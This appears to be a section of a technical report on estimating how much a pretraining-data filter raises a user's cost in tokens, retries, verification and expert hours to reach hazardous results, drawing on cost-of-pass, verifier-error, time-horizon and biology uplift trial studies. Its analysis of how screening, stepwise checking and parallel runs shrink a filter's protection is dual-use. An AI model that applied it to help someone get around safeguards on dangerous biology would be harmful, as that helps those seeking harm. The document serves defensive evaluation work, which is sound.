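A user can put 10 million tokens into a single run or split them across ten parallel runs of 1 million each. At 100 tokens a second per run, the single run takes about 28 hours and the parallel runs take less than three.

Splitting a budget across several short runs can succeed more often than spending it all on one long run. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that used the whole budget with ten runs that used a tenth each, and counted a success if any of the ten was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the ten short runs raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, they raised it from 50% to 78%. The gains were only 3 to 6 percentage points on two software benchmarks and on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics.

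Each short run also has to be long enough to make progress. Splitting the budget began to help at about 219,000 total tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. A filtered model that has to rebuild missing knowledge step by step may also need longer runs than its unfiltered twin, so evaluators should try several ways of dividing the budget for each model.

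Tokens are a rough guide to time even when the work isn't split up. *DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark on which agents design algorithms, ranked eleven models by average time and by average tokens, and the correlation between the rankings was only 0.47. Claude Sonnet 5 used more tokens per problem when it reflected on its failures (133,300 versus 105,100) but took less time.

Tokens also don't convert into money at a single rate. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) used an early-2025 price list in which OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $60 per million written, while the smaller o3-mini cost $1.10 and $4.40. A filtered model and its twin have the same design and should cost the same to run per token, so the ratio of their costs equals the ratio of their token counts if both read and write in the same proportions.

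### Cost-of-pass

Erol and colleagues define the cost-of-pass of a model on a problem as the expected cost of one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success per attempt

The cost-of-pass is the cost of one attempt multiplied by the mean number of attempts needed for a success, which is one divided by the chance of success. If the model can never solve the problem, the cost-of-pass is infinite. The paper estimated the chance of success and the cost per attempt by running ten models eight times on each of up to 128 questions per dataset and multiplying the tokens used by their price.

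An infinite cost on one question would make the average over a dataset infinite, so Erol and colleagues let the user fall back on a human expert. They put the expert's price at $58 a question for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With this fallback, a correct answer cost an average of $18.58 with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and $8.07 with o1. An attempt cost about 0.02 cents with Llama and 25 cents with o1, but o1 was cheaper overall because it left far fewer questions for the expert. Anyone able to hire a willing expert would have the same fallback, which would limit how much a filter could add to their costs.

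Multiple-choice questions distort cost-of-pass because a model can answer some correctly by guessing. When Erol and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to pick an option at random, its cost-of-pass on GPQA Diamond was $0.00021, far below any serious model's. Guessing would also make a filter look weak. If the twin answers 60% of four-option questions correctly and the filtered model only guesses, the cost ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.25, or 2.4, even though the filtered model knows nothing about the subject. Cost ratios should therefore be measured with open-ended questions.

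### Adding the cost of checking

Erol and colleagues leave checking out of their main results but suggest adding it to the cost of each attempt. Let g be the cost of producing an answer, v the cost of checking it and p the chance that it is right. A user who checks each answer in turn until one passes, with a checker that makes no mistakes, pays on average

cost per verified success = (g + v) ÷ p

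Suppose an answer costs $0.50, and filtering cuts the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.01:

| | Unfiltered twin | Filtered model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free checking | $5 | $50 | 10 |
| $200 per check | $2,005 | $20,050 | 10 |
| $200 per check, plus $10,000 that both users must spend | $12,005 | $30,050 | 2.5 |

If each check costs $200, a verified success still costs 10 times as much with the filtered model as with its twin, but the difference rises from $45 to $18,045. Almost anyone can afford an extra $45. With the $200 checks, a user with $10,000 can afford 49 attempts, which give a 99% chance of success with the twin and 39% with the filtered model.

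The fixed $10,000 could be for equipment or training that both users need. Filtering doesn't change this cost, so including it lowers the ratio. If checking were free, the totals would be almost equal, at $10,005 with the twin and $10,050 with the filtered model. But the user pays the fixed cost only once. Someone who wants 100 different successes, each as hard as the first, would pay $210,500 with the twin and $2,015,000 with the filtered model, which brings the ratio back up to 9.6.

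Expensive checks can also make token counts nearly irrelevant. If the filtered model needs ten times as many tokens per attempt, each answer costs $5 instead of $0.50. That raises the ratio from 10 to 100 if checking is free, but only to 10.2 if each check costs $200.

These are averages, and Erol and colleagues acknowledge that cost-of-pass doesn't capture variance. If each check costs $200, a user who wants a 90% chance of success needs enough money for 22 attempts with the twin ($4,411) or 230 with the filtered model ($46,115). Both totals are more than twice the corresponding average.

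### When the checker makes mistakes

Pass@k and the formula above assume a perfect checker. Most real checkers reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones. A checker's sensitivity is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

Suppose a checker has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If the twin is right 10% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers the checker accepts 90 of the 100 right ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so about 67% of the accepted answers are right. If the filtered model is right 1% of the time, the checker accepts 9 of the 10 right answers and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so only about 15% of the accepted answers are right.

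More attempts don't help. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a user who draws N answers to one question and picks at random among those the checker accepts:

chance of ending with a right answer = (a ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s is the chance that the checker accepts an answer, and a is the chance that an answer is right and accepted. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the result approaches a ÷ s, which is 67% for the twin and 15% for the filtered model. Spending more can't raise the result above that limit unless the user finds a better checker.

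An evaluator who counts accepted answers as successes would badly underrate the filter. The twin averages 7.4 attempts per accepted answer and the filtered model 17, a ratio of only 2.3. The ratio is still 10 for answers that are both accepted and correct.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed the same limit with real programs. They generated at least 200 solutions to each HumanEval problem, used the original tests as the checker, and then ran a much more thorough set of tests to see which accepted programs worked. Weaker models had a larger share of accepted programs that were wrong. For several weak models, even unlimited retries could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because the programs that passed the original tests were right less often than GPT-4o's first try.

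They also calculated when a user should stop trying, assuming that a correct program earns one point and a wrong one that gets accepted loses some. When the loss was four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with no penalty for computation. The models solve easy problems within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard problems, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

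Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured this effect in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed before an automatic checker accepted a solution, then asked human experts to re-mark the accepted solutions. The experts found errors in 28% of solutions that took two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight. Two language models re-marked the same solutions and marked only 24% and 13% of the last group as wrong. An evaluator who relied on such a model to mark a filtered model's rare successes could therefore count many false ones.

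The 15% figure assumes that the checker catches the two models' mistakes equally often, which may not be true. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but these are harder to spot. If a filtered model's errors are cruder than its twin's and only 1% of them get through, 48% of its accepted answers would be right instead of 15%. Evaluators need to measure the checker's false-positive rate separately for each model.

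If two checks made independent mistakes, requiring an answer to pass both would raise the share of the filtered model's accepted answers that are right from 15% to 77%. In practice, checkers tend to accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar had eight language models judge mathematics answers and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one made almost no difference on those answers, but on GPQA it raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points when the user had 64 answers to choose from.

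A different kind of check may help more than repetition. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a method that breaks a research question into smaller ones and checks each candidate answer against the evidence for every part. On a set of difficult search questions, the method's accuracy rose from 49.5% with one answer to 70.0% with 16, while the accuracy of majority voting hardly rose. Such checks also use tokens, so v is not zero even when no human is involved. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) compares checkers that write out their reasoning with checkers that only output a score, and concludes that the score-only checkers, which use less compute, are more practical on a realistic budget.

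**Screening before an expensive test.** A mediocre checker can be very useful if the user can follow it with a reliable but costly test. Suppose the checker with 90% sensitivity and 5% false positives is free, and the user pays for the $200 test only when the checker accepts an answer. The twin's user now runs 1.5 tests per success instead of 10, and the filtered model's user runs 6.5 instead of 100. Total costs per success fall to about $306 and $1,356, and the ratio between them falls from 10 to 4.4. Screening helps the filtered model's user more because that user had many more wrong answers to reject. A cost ratio that ignores cheap screening will overstate the protection.

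Measuring how success grows with the number of answers is also expensive for the evaluator. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) considers a user who keeps the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers to each of 100 questions. Generating 6,400 answers is enough to plot success against the number of answers, but a standard design needs 192,000 to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every point on the curve is within about 3 percentage points of the true value. The paper's method achieved this with 79,133. An evaluator comparing a filtered model with its unfiltered twin would need two such curves.

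### Checking along the way

Many real tasks have several steps, and a user may be able to check each one before going on. Suppose a software job has ten steps, all of which must be right for the job to succeed. The twin gets each step right with probability 0.9, and the filtered model with probability 0.7.

A user who checks only the finished job has to start again after any failure. The twin completes all ten steps with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, and the filtered model with probability 0.7^10, or 2.8%. A user who checks each step repeats only the step that failed, so each step takes an average of 1/0.9 tries with the twin and 1/0.7 with the filtered model.

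| | Steps run per success, twin | Steps run per success, filtered model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check only at the end | 28.7 | 354 | 12.3 |
| Check every step | 11.1 | 14.3 | 1.3 |

So the same two models differ by a factor of 12 or by less than a third, depending on when the user can detect a mistake.

Users will choose the cheaper approach, which may differ between the two models. Suppose each step costs $1 to run and each check costs $200. With the twin, checking only at the end costs $602 per success and checking every step costs $2,233. With the filtered model, the same two approaches cost $7,434 and $2,871. If each user takes the cheaper approach, a success costs about 4.8 times as much with the filtered model as with the twin ($2,871 ÷ $602).

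The example spreads the filter's effect evenly over the steps, but a filter might leave nine steps unaffected and make one very hard. If the filtered model's chance of success on that step is 0.01 and it matches the twin on the rest, it needs 90 times as many steps as the twin when the user checks only at the end, and about 10 times as many when the user checks every step. Checking every step is much better at limiting the extra steps when the filter makes many steps slightly harder than when it makes one step much harder.

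It also works only if the user can return to the point just before the mistake. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of the code, but a cook who burns the sauce at step nine may have to buy the ingredients again, in which case the earlier checks save much less.

### Where checks are cheap

Formal mathematics has the best checkers. A proof checker is a program that verifies every line of a proof. It takes almost no compute to run and does not accept false proofs, though someone must still make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant. Some ordinary calculations are nearly as easy to check. For example, a single division shows that 353, the wrong answer in the prime-factor example, doesn't divide 2019^8 + 1.

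Checking software also takes few resources, but it is less reliable. Stroebl and colleagues class both unit tests and language-model judges as imperfect checkers. One faulty program they examined handled whole numbers correctly but mishandled decimals, which the original tests did not cover.

Answers in medicine and other expert subjects are harder to check. McFadyen and colleagues consider it realistic to tell a model whether its answer is right when code execution, formal proofs or tool outputs can verify it, but less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning. In such subjects, users have to rely on their own knowledge, pay an expert or trust another model. Arbitrary facts, such as the details of a deleted novel, can only be checked against the missing text or another record of it, and a user who has either doesn't need the model's answer.

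In much of biology and chemistry, only an experiment can show whether a procedure works. Each check takes materials, equipment and perhaps weeks of waiting, and a failed experiment may not reveal which step was wrong. Filtering can therefore add far more money and time than it does in software, even if it lowers the chance of success per attempt by the same amount. But the equipment is a large fixed cost with or without filtering, which lowers the ratio of filtered to unfiltered cost for someone who needs only one success.

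Mathematics and software are attractive proxy tasks because their answers are cheap and quick to mark, but for the same reason an evaluator can learn little from them about the money and time needed for checking in a laboratory subject. An evaluator can use them to estimate how many more attempts and tokens a user needs when the model is filtered. Converting that estimate into money or weeks requires separate figures for how much each check costs, how long it takes, how often it is wrong and how many intermediate steps a user can check.

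## How are human expert hours counted?

"Expert hours" can mean the time a skilled person would need to do a task without AI, the time a user spends working with a model, or the time an evaluator spends getting the model to perform well. Derivation cost measures what the user spends, so only the user's time counts toward it.

Counting baseline or preparation hours as working hours can hide the effect of a filter. Suppose a data-analysis job takes a skilled programmer 40 hours alone, 5 hours with the unfiltered twin and 20 hours with the filtered model. The ratio of filtered to unfiltered working hours is 20 ÷ 5, or 4. Adding the 40 hours to both sides gives 60 ÷ 45, or 1.3. Also adding 80 hours that the evaluators spent preparing the models lowers the ratio to 140 ÷ 125, or 1.1.

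The time a job takes without AI still limits the ratio. A programmer who can finish alone in 40 hours has no reason to spend 60 with a filtered model, so the ratio for that user can't go above 40 ÷ 5, or 8. A novice who can't do the job alone has no such limit, unless they can hire someone who can.

Evaluators' time is harder to count. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Part of that time goes to choosing and adjusting a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. An attacker who had to build a similar scaffold would do that work once and could reuse the result on every task, while one who could download it would have almost no work to do. Evaluators should therefore report their own hours separately and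 say how much of the work a user would have to repeat.

A record of the user's time needs to show what they were doing, as well as when they started and finished. In a note on the limits of its time estimates, METR (2026) lists four such activities: writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and writing code by hand. It suggests screen recordings or logs from code editors as sources of this data. Waiting adds to elapsed time, but it adds to working time only if the user can't do something else meanwhile.

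To combine hours with tokens, an evaluator has to convert both into a common unit such as dollars, as METR (2026) points out in a review of ways to measure ability. If the programmer's time is worth $100 an hour, 5 hours and $2 of tokens with the twin come to $502, while 20 hours and $200 of tokens with the filtered model come to $2,200. The total cost is about 4.4 times higher with the filtered model, although the token cost alone is 100 times higher.

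### Timing a skilled person

For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts (the nth root of the product of n times). It leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

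The type of average used and whether failed attempts count can change the answer a lot. Suppose three people finish a task in 1, 2 and 8 hours, and a fourth gives up after 10. The geometric mean of the three successful times is 2.5 hours, and the ordinary mean is 3.7. If the fourth person's time is included, the group spent 21 hours on three successes, or 7 hours per success. METR estimates that on its own data, the ordinary mean would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean.

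On the other hand, METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take, because its contractors start each task without the background that someone in the job would have. Top engineers would also be faster than the people METR hired.

Some "human times" are self-reports or estimates rather than measurements. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task from *HCAST*, one of METR's task collections, that nobody completed in METR's timed attempts. METR's main evidence for the task's length was the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor reports being honest but distrusts the incentive. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used real solving times for some benchmarks and small trials for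 others, and had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the rest.

### Do longer tasks need more tokens?

Human time is useful for planning an evaluation, because it gives a rough idea of how many tokens a model will need. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the two on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cybersecurity tasks of its own. For each task, the researchers took the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it. The software data came from 20 models and the cybersecurity data from 11, the latest of them released in April 2026. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the fewest tokens rise with human time as a power law:

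fewest tokens ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

On the fitted curve, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. These figures rise much faster than the curve, on which an hour-long task needs only about 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, so the rule of thumb is best treated as a loose illustration.

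AISI describes the variation around the trend as significant, and has tested the trend only on software and cybersecurity. Using the fewest tokens from any successful run could also bias the exponent b. Tasks that no agent solved drop out, and because these may be the ones that need the most tokens, b could be too low. Easy tasks probably have more successful runs, and so more chances of an unusually short one, which could make b too high.

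A similar pattern appears in mathematics. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares tokens per correct answer with the times of the five fastest human solvers on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. For GPT-5.4, tokens rose with human time to the power 0.644, so a problem that took people ten times as long needed 4.4 times as many tokens. On logarithmic scales, human time explained 54% of the variation in tokens. The analysis includes only problems that the model got right at least half the time, so it also leaves out the hardest ones.

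The link between human time and token use is weaker in ordinary software maintenance. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examines 500 repair tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark. Experts had estimated how long each task would take a human engineer, and the rank correlation between those estimates and the tokens agents used was 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. These figures include all the tokens the agents used, even on wasted effort, while AISI looked only at the most efficient successful attempt.

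Human hours can't be converted to tokens at a fixed rate. On open-ended programming contests, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds that agents improve quickly at first and then gain less and less from additional tokens, whereas past human contestants kept improving at an increasing rate. Doubling a person's hours may therefore achieve results that doubling an agent's tokens does not.

Human time could also be misleading for a filtered model, because the people in these comparisons could use what they had learned, while the model may have to work out what the filter removed. Suppose a problem takes an expert one hour with the standard results available and ten hours if the expert has to derive them first. If AISI's curve applied, the filtered model would need five to ten times as many tokens as its unfiltered twin. AISI did not compare filtered and unfiltered models, so this is only a starting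 guess for how many tokens to allow.

### Measuring expert help in bits

Hours show how long an expert worked, but not how much help the model needed. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure that help in bits. Experts chose among several possible next steps that an agent had produced, and the researchers converted the choices into bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer, and picking one of 16 equally likely steps takes 4 bits. If the agent would take the right step with probability p, pointing it out takes −log₂ p bits.

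Suppose a software job has three steps, and the user can tell only at the end whether it worked:

| | Twin's chance | Bits needed | Filtered model's chance | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Step 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/16 | 4 |
| Whole job | 1/4 | 2 | 1/32 | 5 |

Without help, the twin needs 4 attempts on average and the filtered model needs 32, which is 8 times as many. The two models differ by 3 bits of expert help, which matches this ratio because each extra bit doubles the number of unaided attempts (2³ = 8). The expert's choices can therefore replace many retries.

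A novice can't supply the bits, and the number of bits doesn't measure how long an expert takes to supply them. An expert might recognise the right step in ten seconds or need a day of calculations to find it, and the number of bits would be the same. The method works best when the right step appears among the options. If the filter removed a fact so thoroughly that the right step never appears, the expert has to write it out, and the number of bits then depends on the probability the model assigns to that text.

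The 2024 scores describe agents far weaker than today's, and later work has mostly measured human involvement in other ways. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Phuong and colleagues for a different method, scoring an agent by the milestones it reaches instead of by pass or fail. It also lists trials in which people attempt a task with a model's help. METR's review uses money, time or tokens as its units, and cites the GDPval benchmark, which includes the cost of expert review and of redoing bad work.

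Suppose an expert takes 1 hour to review a model's report and, if it is unacceptable, 10 hours to write a new one. If 80% of the unfiltered twin's reports are acceptable, the expert spends an average of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 hours per acceptable report. If only 20% of the filtered model's reports are acceptable, the average is 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 hours, which is 3 times as long. With the same twin, the ratio could never exceed 11 ÷ 3, or about 3.7, because the expert would spend at most 11 hours reviewing a report and writing a new one.

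### Trials of people with and without AI

The most direct way to count a user's hours is to watch people work. In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign participants to groups at random, so that differences between the groups' results are due to the treatment or to chance. Researchers usually run these trials to measure "uplift", which, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), most commonly means a change in human performance attributable to AI access.

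*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. Of the 153 participants, all with little laboratory experience, 77 had access to AI models and the internet, and 76 had access to the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that together modelled a virology workflow using harmless materials, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks.

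Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems. Time limits ranged from 1.5 hours for most of the multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for the longest task. Ten participants without scientific training answered written questions over two months, switching between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who could program, typically did one coding task each, either with AI or without it.

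| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Estimated effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | Success ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues: growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | Success ratio 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues: accuracy on computer tasks | Over 17% | About 5% | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

Novices' accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5 in the study by Zhang and colleagues. They describe the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The effect is still large, and the review reasonably takes the two trials to suggest that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work.

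Both trials compared people who had commercial models, from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with people who did not. Neither compared a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one. Hong and colleagues used versions without safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests or answers and are separate from filtering the training data. The trials therefore give an idea of how much help a filter could remove, without measuring a filter's actual effect.

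On the longest task in Zhang and colleagues' study, participants with AI scored 0.534 and those without it scored 0.582, which was not a statistically clear difference. The researchers suggest that this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. If that's right, a filter would add few hours for someone who already has the right document. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

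People also don't always use a model as well as they could. On a molecular biology test, assisted novices scored 25.3%, while the best model working alone scored 49.2%. Evaluators who timed those novices would overestimate the hours a user needs, since copying the model's answer would be quicker and more accurate. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, the assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

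Both trials are also dated. They mainly tested models from mid-2025, and METR estimated in January 2026 that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete had grown about sixfold in nine months.

Experts could benefit from a model differently than novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that specialists will gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while experts in neighbouring fields will use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A trial that counted only successes could miss the benefit to a specialist who would have succeeded without the model but finished in half the time with it. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which draws on the 153-person trial, calls for researchers to start piloting studies of experts now, and warns that these will be much harder to design and run.

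### Why the hours are uncertain

Only nine people completed the three core tasks in the laboratory trial, four with AI and five without. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The interval in the table is so wide that AI access could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

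Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or 148 hours. Dividing the total hours by the number of successes gives roughly 2,800 hours per success with AI and 2,200 without it. Participants spent some of that time on other tasks, and there were too few successes for the difference to mean much, but the totals show how many hours of work a trial may need to observe a single success. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between a filtered model whose users succeed 6% of the time and an otherwise identical unfiltered model whose users succeed 12% of the time.

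In the laboratory trial, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at growing cells (95% interval 1.2 to 2.9). AI access was associated with about 1.8 times the odds. If a small trial happened to put the abler people in one group, researchers could easily mistake their skill for an effect of the model. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, ten people supplied all the answers to the written questions, so the results depend heavily on those ten.

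Comparisons between novices and experts need care when the two groups have different amounts of time. Assisted novices scored 27.7% on the virology test VCT and experts scored 22.2%, but the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30.

People get better as a trial goes on, so the hours before a first success overstate how long a second would take. If the same people work both with and without AI, they may also carry over what they learned from the model, which would make the two conditions look more alike. The tools can also change during a trial. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the laboratory trial, and the AI group could use it from then on.

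Users may still use a model poorly when the trial ends. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Their heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, while McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 10 million for a single task. The two studies may count tokens differently. People who used the models more did not do clearly better at growing cells.

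A person who hasn't succeeded when the trial ends is censored, just like a run that hits its token budget. Half the AI group had succeeded at growing cells by day 31, and half the other group by day 45. The other core tasks have no median time to success because fewer than half of either group succeeded.

Researchers can avoid this problem by counting everyone who had not succeeded as having taken the whole trial. For growing cells, that gives an average of 33.3 days with AI and 39.3 without, a difference of 6 days (95% interval 1 to 11). These figures depend on when the trial stopped. They also don't measure working time, because participants spent only four hours a day in the laboratory and divided that time among several tasks.

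Looking only at people who succeeded can be even more misleading. Fewer than one in five participants succeeded at assembling DNA, but those who did needed a median of two attempts in both groups, which makes the task look easier than it was. A greater share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Some of those people might have finished with a few more weeks, so a longer trial might have found a larger effect of AI.

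Tacit laboratory skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging their health by eye, are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach these skills better than written answers.

This could make a filter's effect on total hours small. If a novice needs 150 hours of bench practice whichever model is used, and getting the instructions takes 5 hours with the twin and 20 with the filtered model, the total rises only from 155 hours to 170. But wrong instructions from a filtered model could add weeks of bench work. In the laboratory trial, even ordinary commercial models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and lists of materials, and a filter might make such mistakes more common.

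## What have studies of filtered models measured so far?

Several research teams have trained models on filtered data and compared them with matching models trained on unfiltered data. They report test scores from a single attempt, how much pretraining the filter cancels out, or how much further training restores the missing knowledge. None set out to measure how much inference, how much time or how many retries a user needs to get a correct answer.

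### Scores from a single attempt

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models in two stages, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of better text with extra science. Their strong filter used only the blocklist in both stages. Their weak filter added the classifier in the second stage to restore harmless documents. By the end of training, the matching unfiltered model got about half of the WMDP-Bio questions right.

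| Test | Unfiltered twin | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Questions that other models guessed from the options alone | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| Stricter version, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Stricter version, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge, 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

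Random guessing would score 25% on these tests. Both filtered models scored about 25% with the options hidden, but 34% to 35% on the stricter multiple-choice version, so "near-random chance" fits only one of the two stricter tests. The nine or ten points above chance could come from leftover knowledge or general tricks for spotting the right option. O'Brien and colleagues suspect such tricks in a related result, where tampering with a filtered model's internal activations raised its multiple-choice score but not its score with the options hidden.

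A filtered model might also score low because the filter removed biology quizzes, leaving the model less used to the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave the twin and the weakly filtered model extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice questions screened with the blocklist. Both gained about two points on the stricter multiple-choice test, the twin rising from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model from 33.9% to 35.8%. This is one of the few direct checks for under-elicitation in a filtered model and its twin, but it tested only familiarity with the format, and neither model could reason before answering.

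Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a much smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so both models in a pair saw the same number of documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above blind guessing, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points.

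If a model picks at random whenever it can't answer a question, the scores imply that the twin could answer 11.6% of the questions without guessing and the filtered model could answer 7.7%. The twin could then answer 1.5 times as many questions, although its raw score was only 1.09 times as high. Neither ratio measures how much more inference or time, or how many more retries, the filtered model would need to reach a hazardous result.

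A classifier that does well in tests doesn't always make a good filter. In the same study, Chen and colleagues tested several classifiers on artificial documents, and the best was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules. But when they used it to recheck the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly raised the WMDP score instead of lowering it. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real web text. Rathi and Radford found the more expected pattern in medicine, where better classifiers made better filters.

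Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The researchers also asked them common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the free-form answers. Filtering by token made correct answers about 10 times rarer according to the paper's text, and up to 20 times rarer according to a figure caption. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one filtered model answered that a cold is "characterized by a lack of heat" and usually occurs below 10°C. More attempts seem unlikely to help a model that confuses the illness with low temperature, but Rathi and Radford report no test of that.

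Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can produce a durable safeguard, but filtering out toxic text or a niche scientific topic does not. They count the filter on gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable model, among the failures. OpenAI's own worst-case study found that filter ineffective. The reason is hard to establish because developers often don't report how much text they removed.

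As a partial explanation, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove nearly all the sources of a scientific fact because the fact is precise and comes from few documents. A model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request, so there is no small set of documents to remove to prevent these behaviors.

### Reading a slowdown off a loss curve

Rathi and Radford compared their smaller models by loss on medical text, because these models were too weak for exam scores to show whether filtering had any effect. Loss is the average of −log(p) over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token based on the tokens before it, so lower loss means better prediction.

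They turned the losses into a compute slowdown in four steps:

1. Train a series of unfiltered models of increasing size and measure each one's loss on medical text. With compute and loss both on logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line.
2. Train a filtered model with a known amount of compute and measure its loss on the same text.
3. Find the point on the unfiltered line that has this loss, and read off the compute.
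4. Divide the filtered model's compute by that figure.

Suppose that unfiltered models trained with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute have medical losses of 5.00, 4.00, 3.20 and 2.56. A filtered model trained with 1,000 units has a loss of 4.00. An unfiltered model reaches 4.00 with 10 units, so the slowdown is 1,000 ÷ 10, or 100. (Rathi and Radford print the ratio the other way up in their appendix, which would make it 1/100.)

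Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. If the filtered model's loss were 5% higher, at 4.20, the slowdown would rise from 100 to about 165.

The models in the study ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold when the filter replaced each medical token with a placeholder, and about 30-fold when it dropped whole documents. Both slowdowns grew with model size, as medical loss fell more slowly with added compute for the filtered models than for the unfiltered ones.

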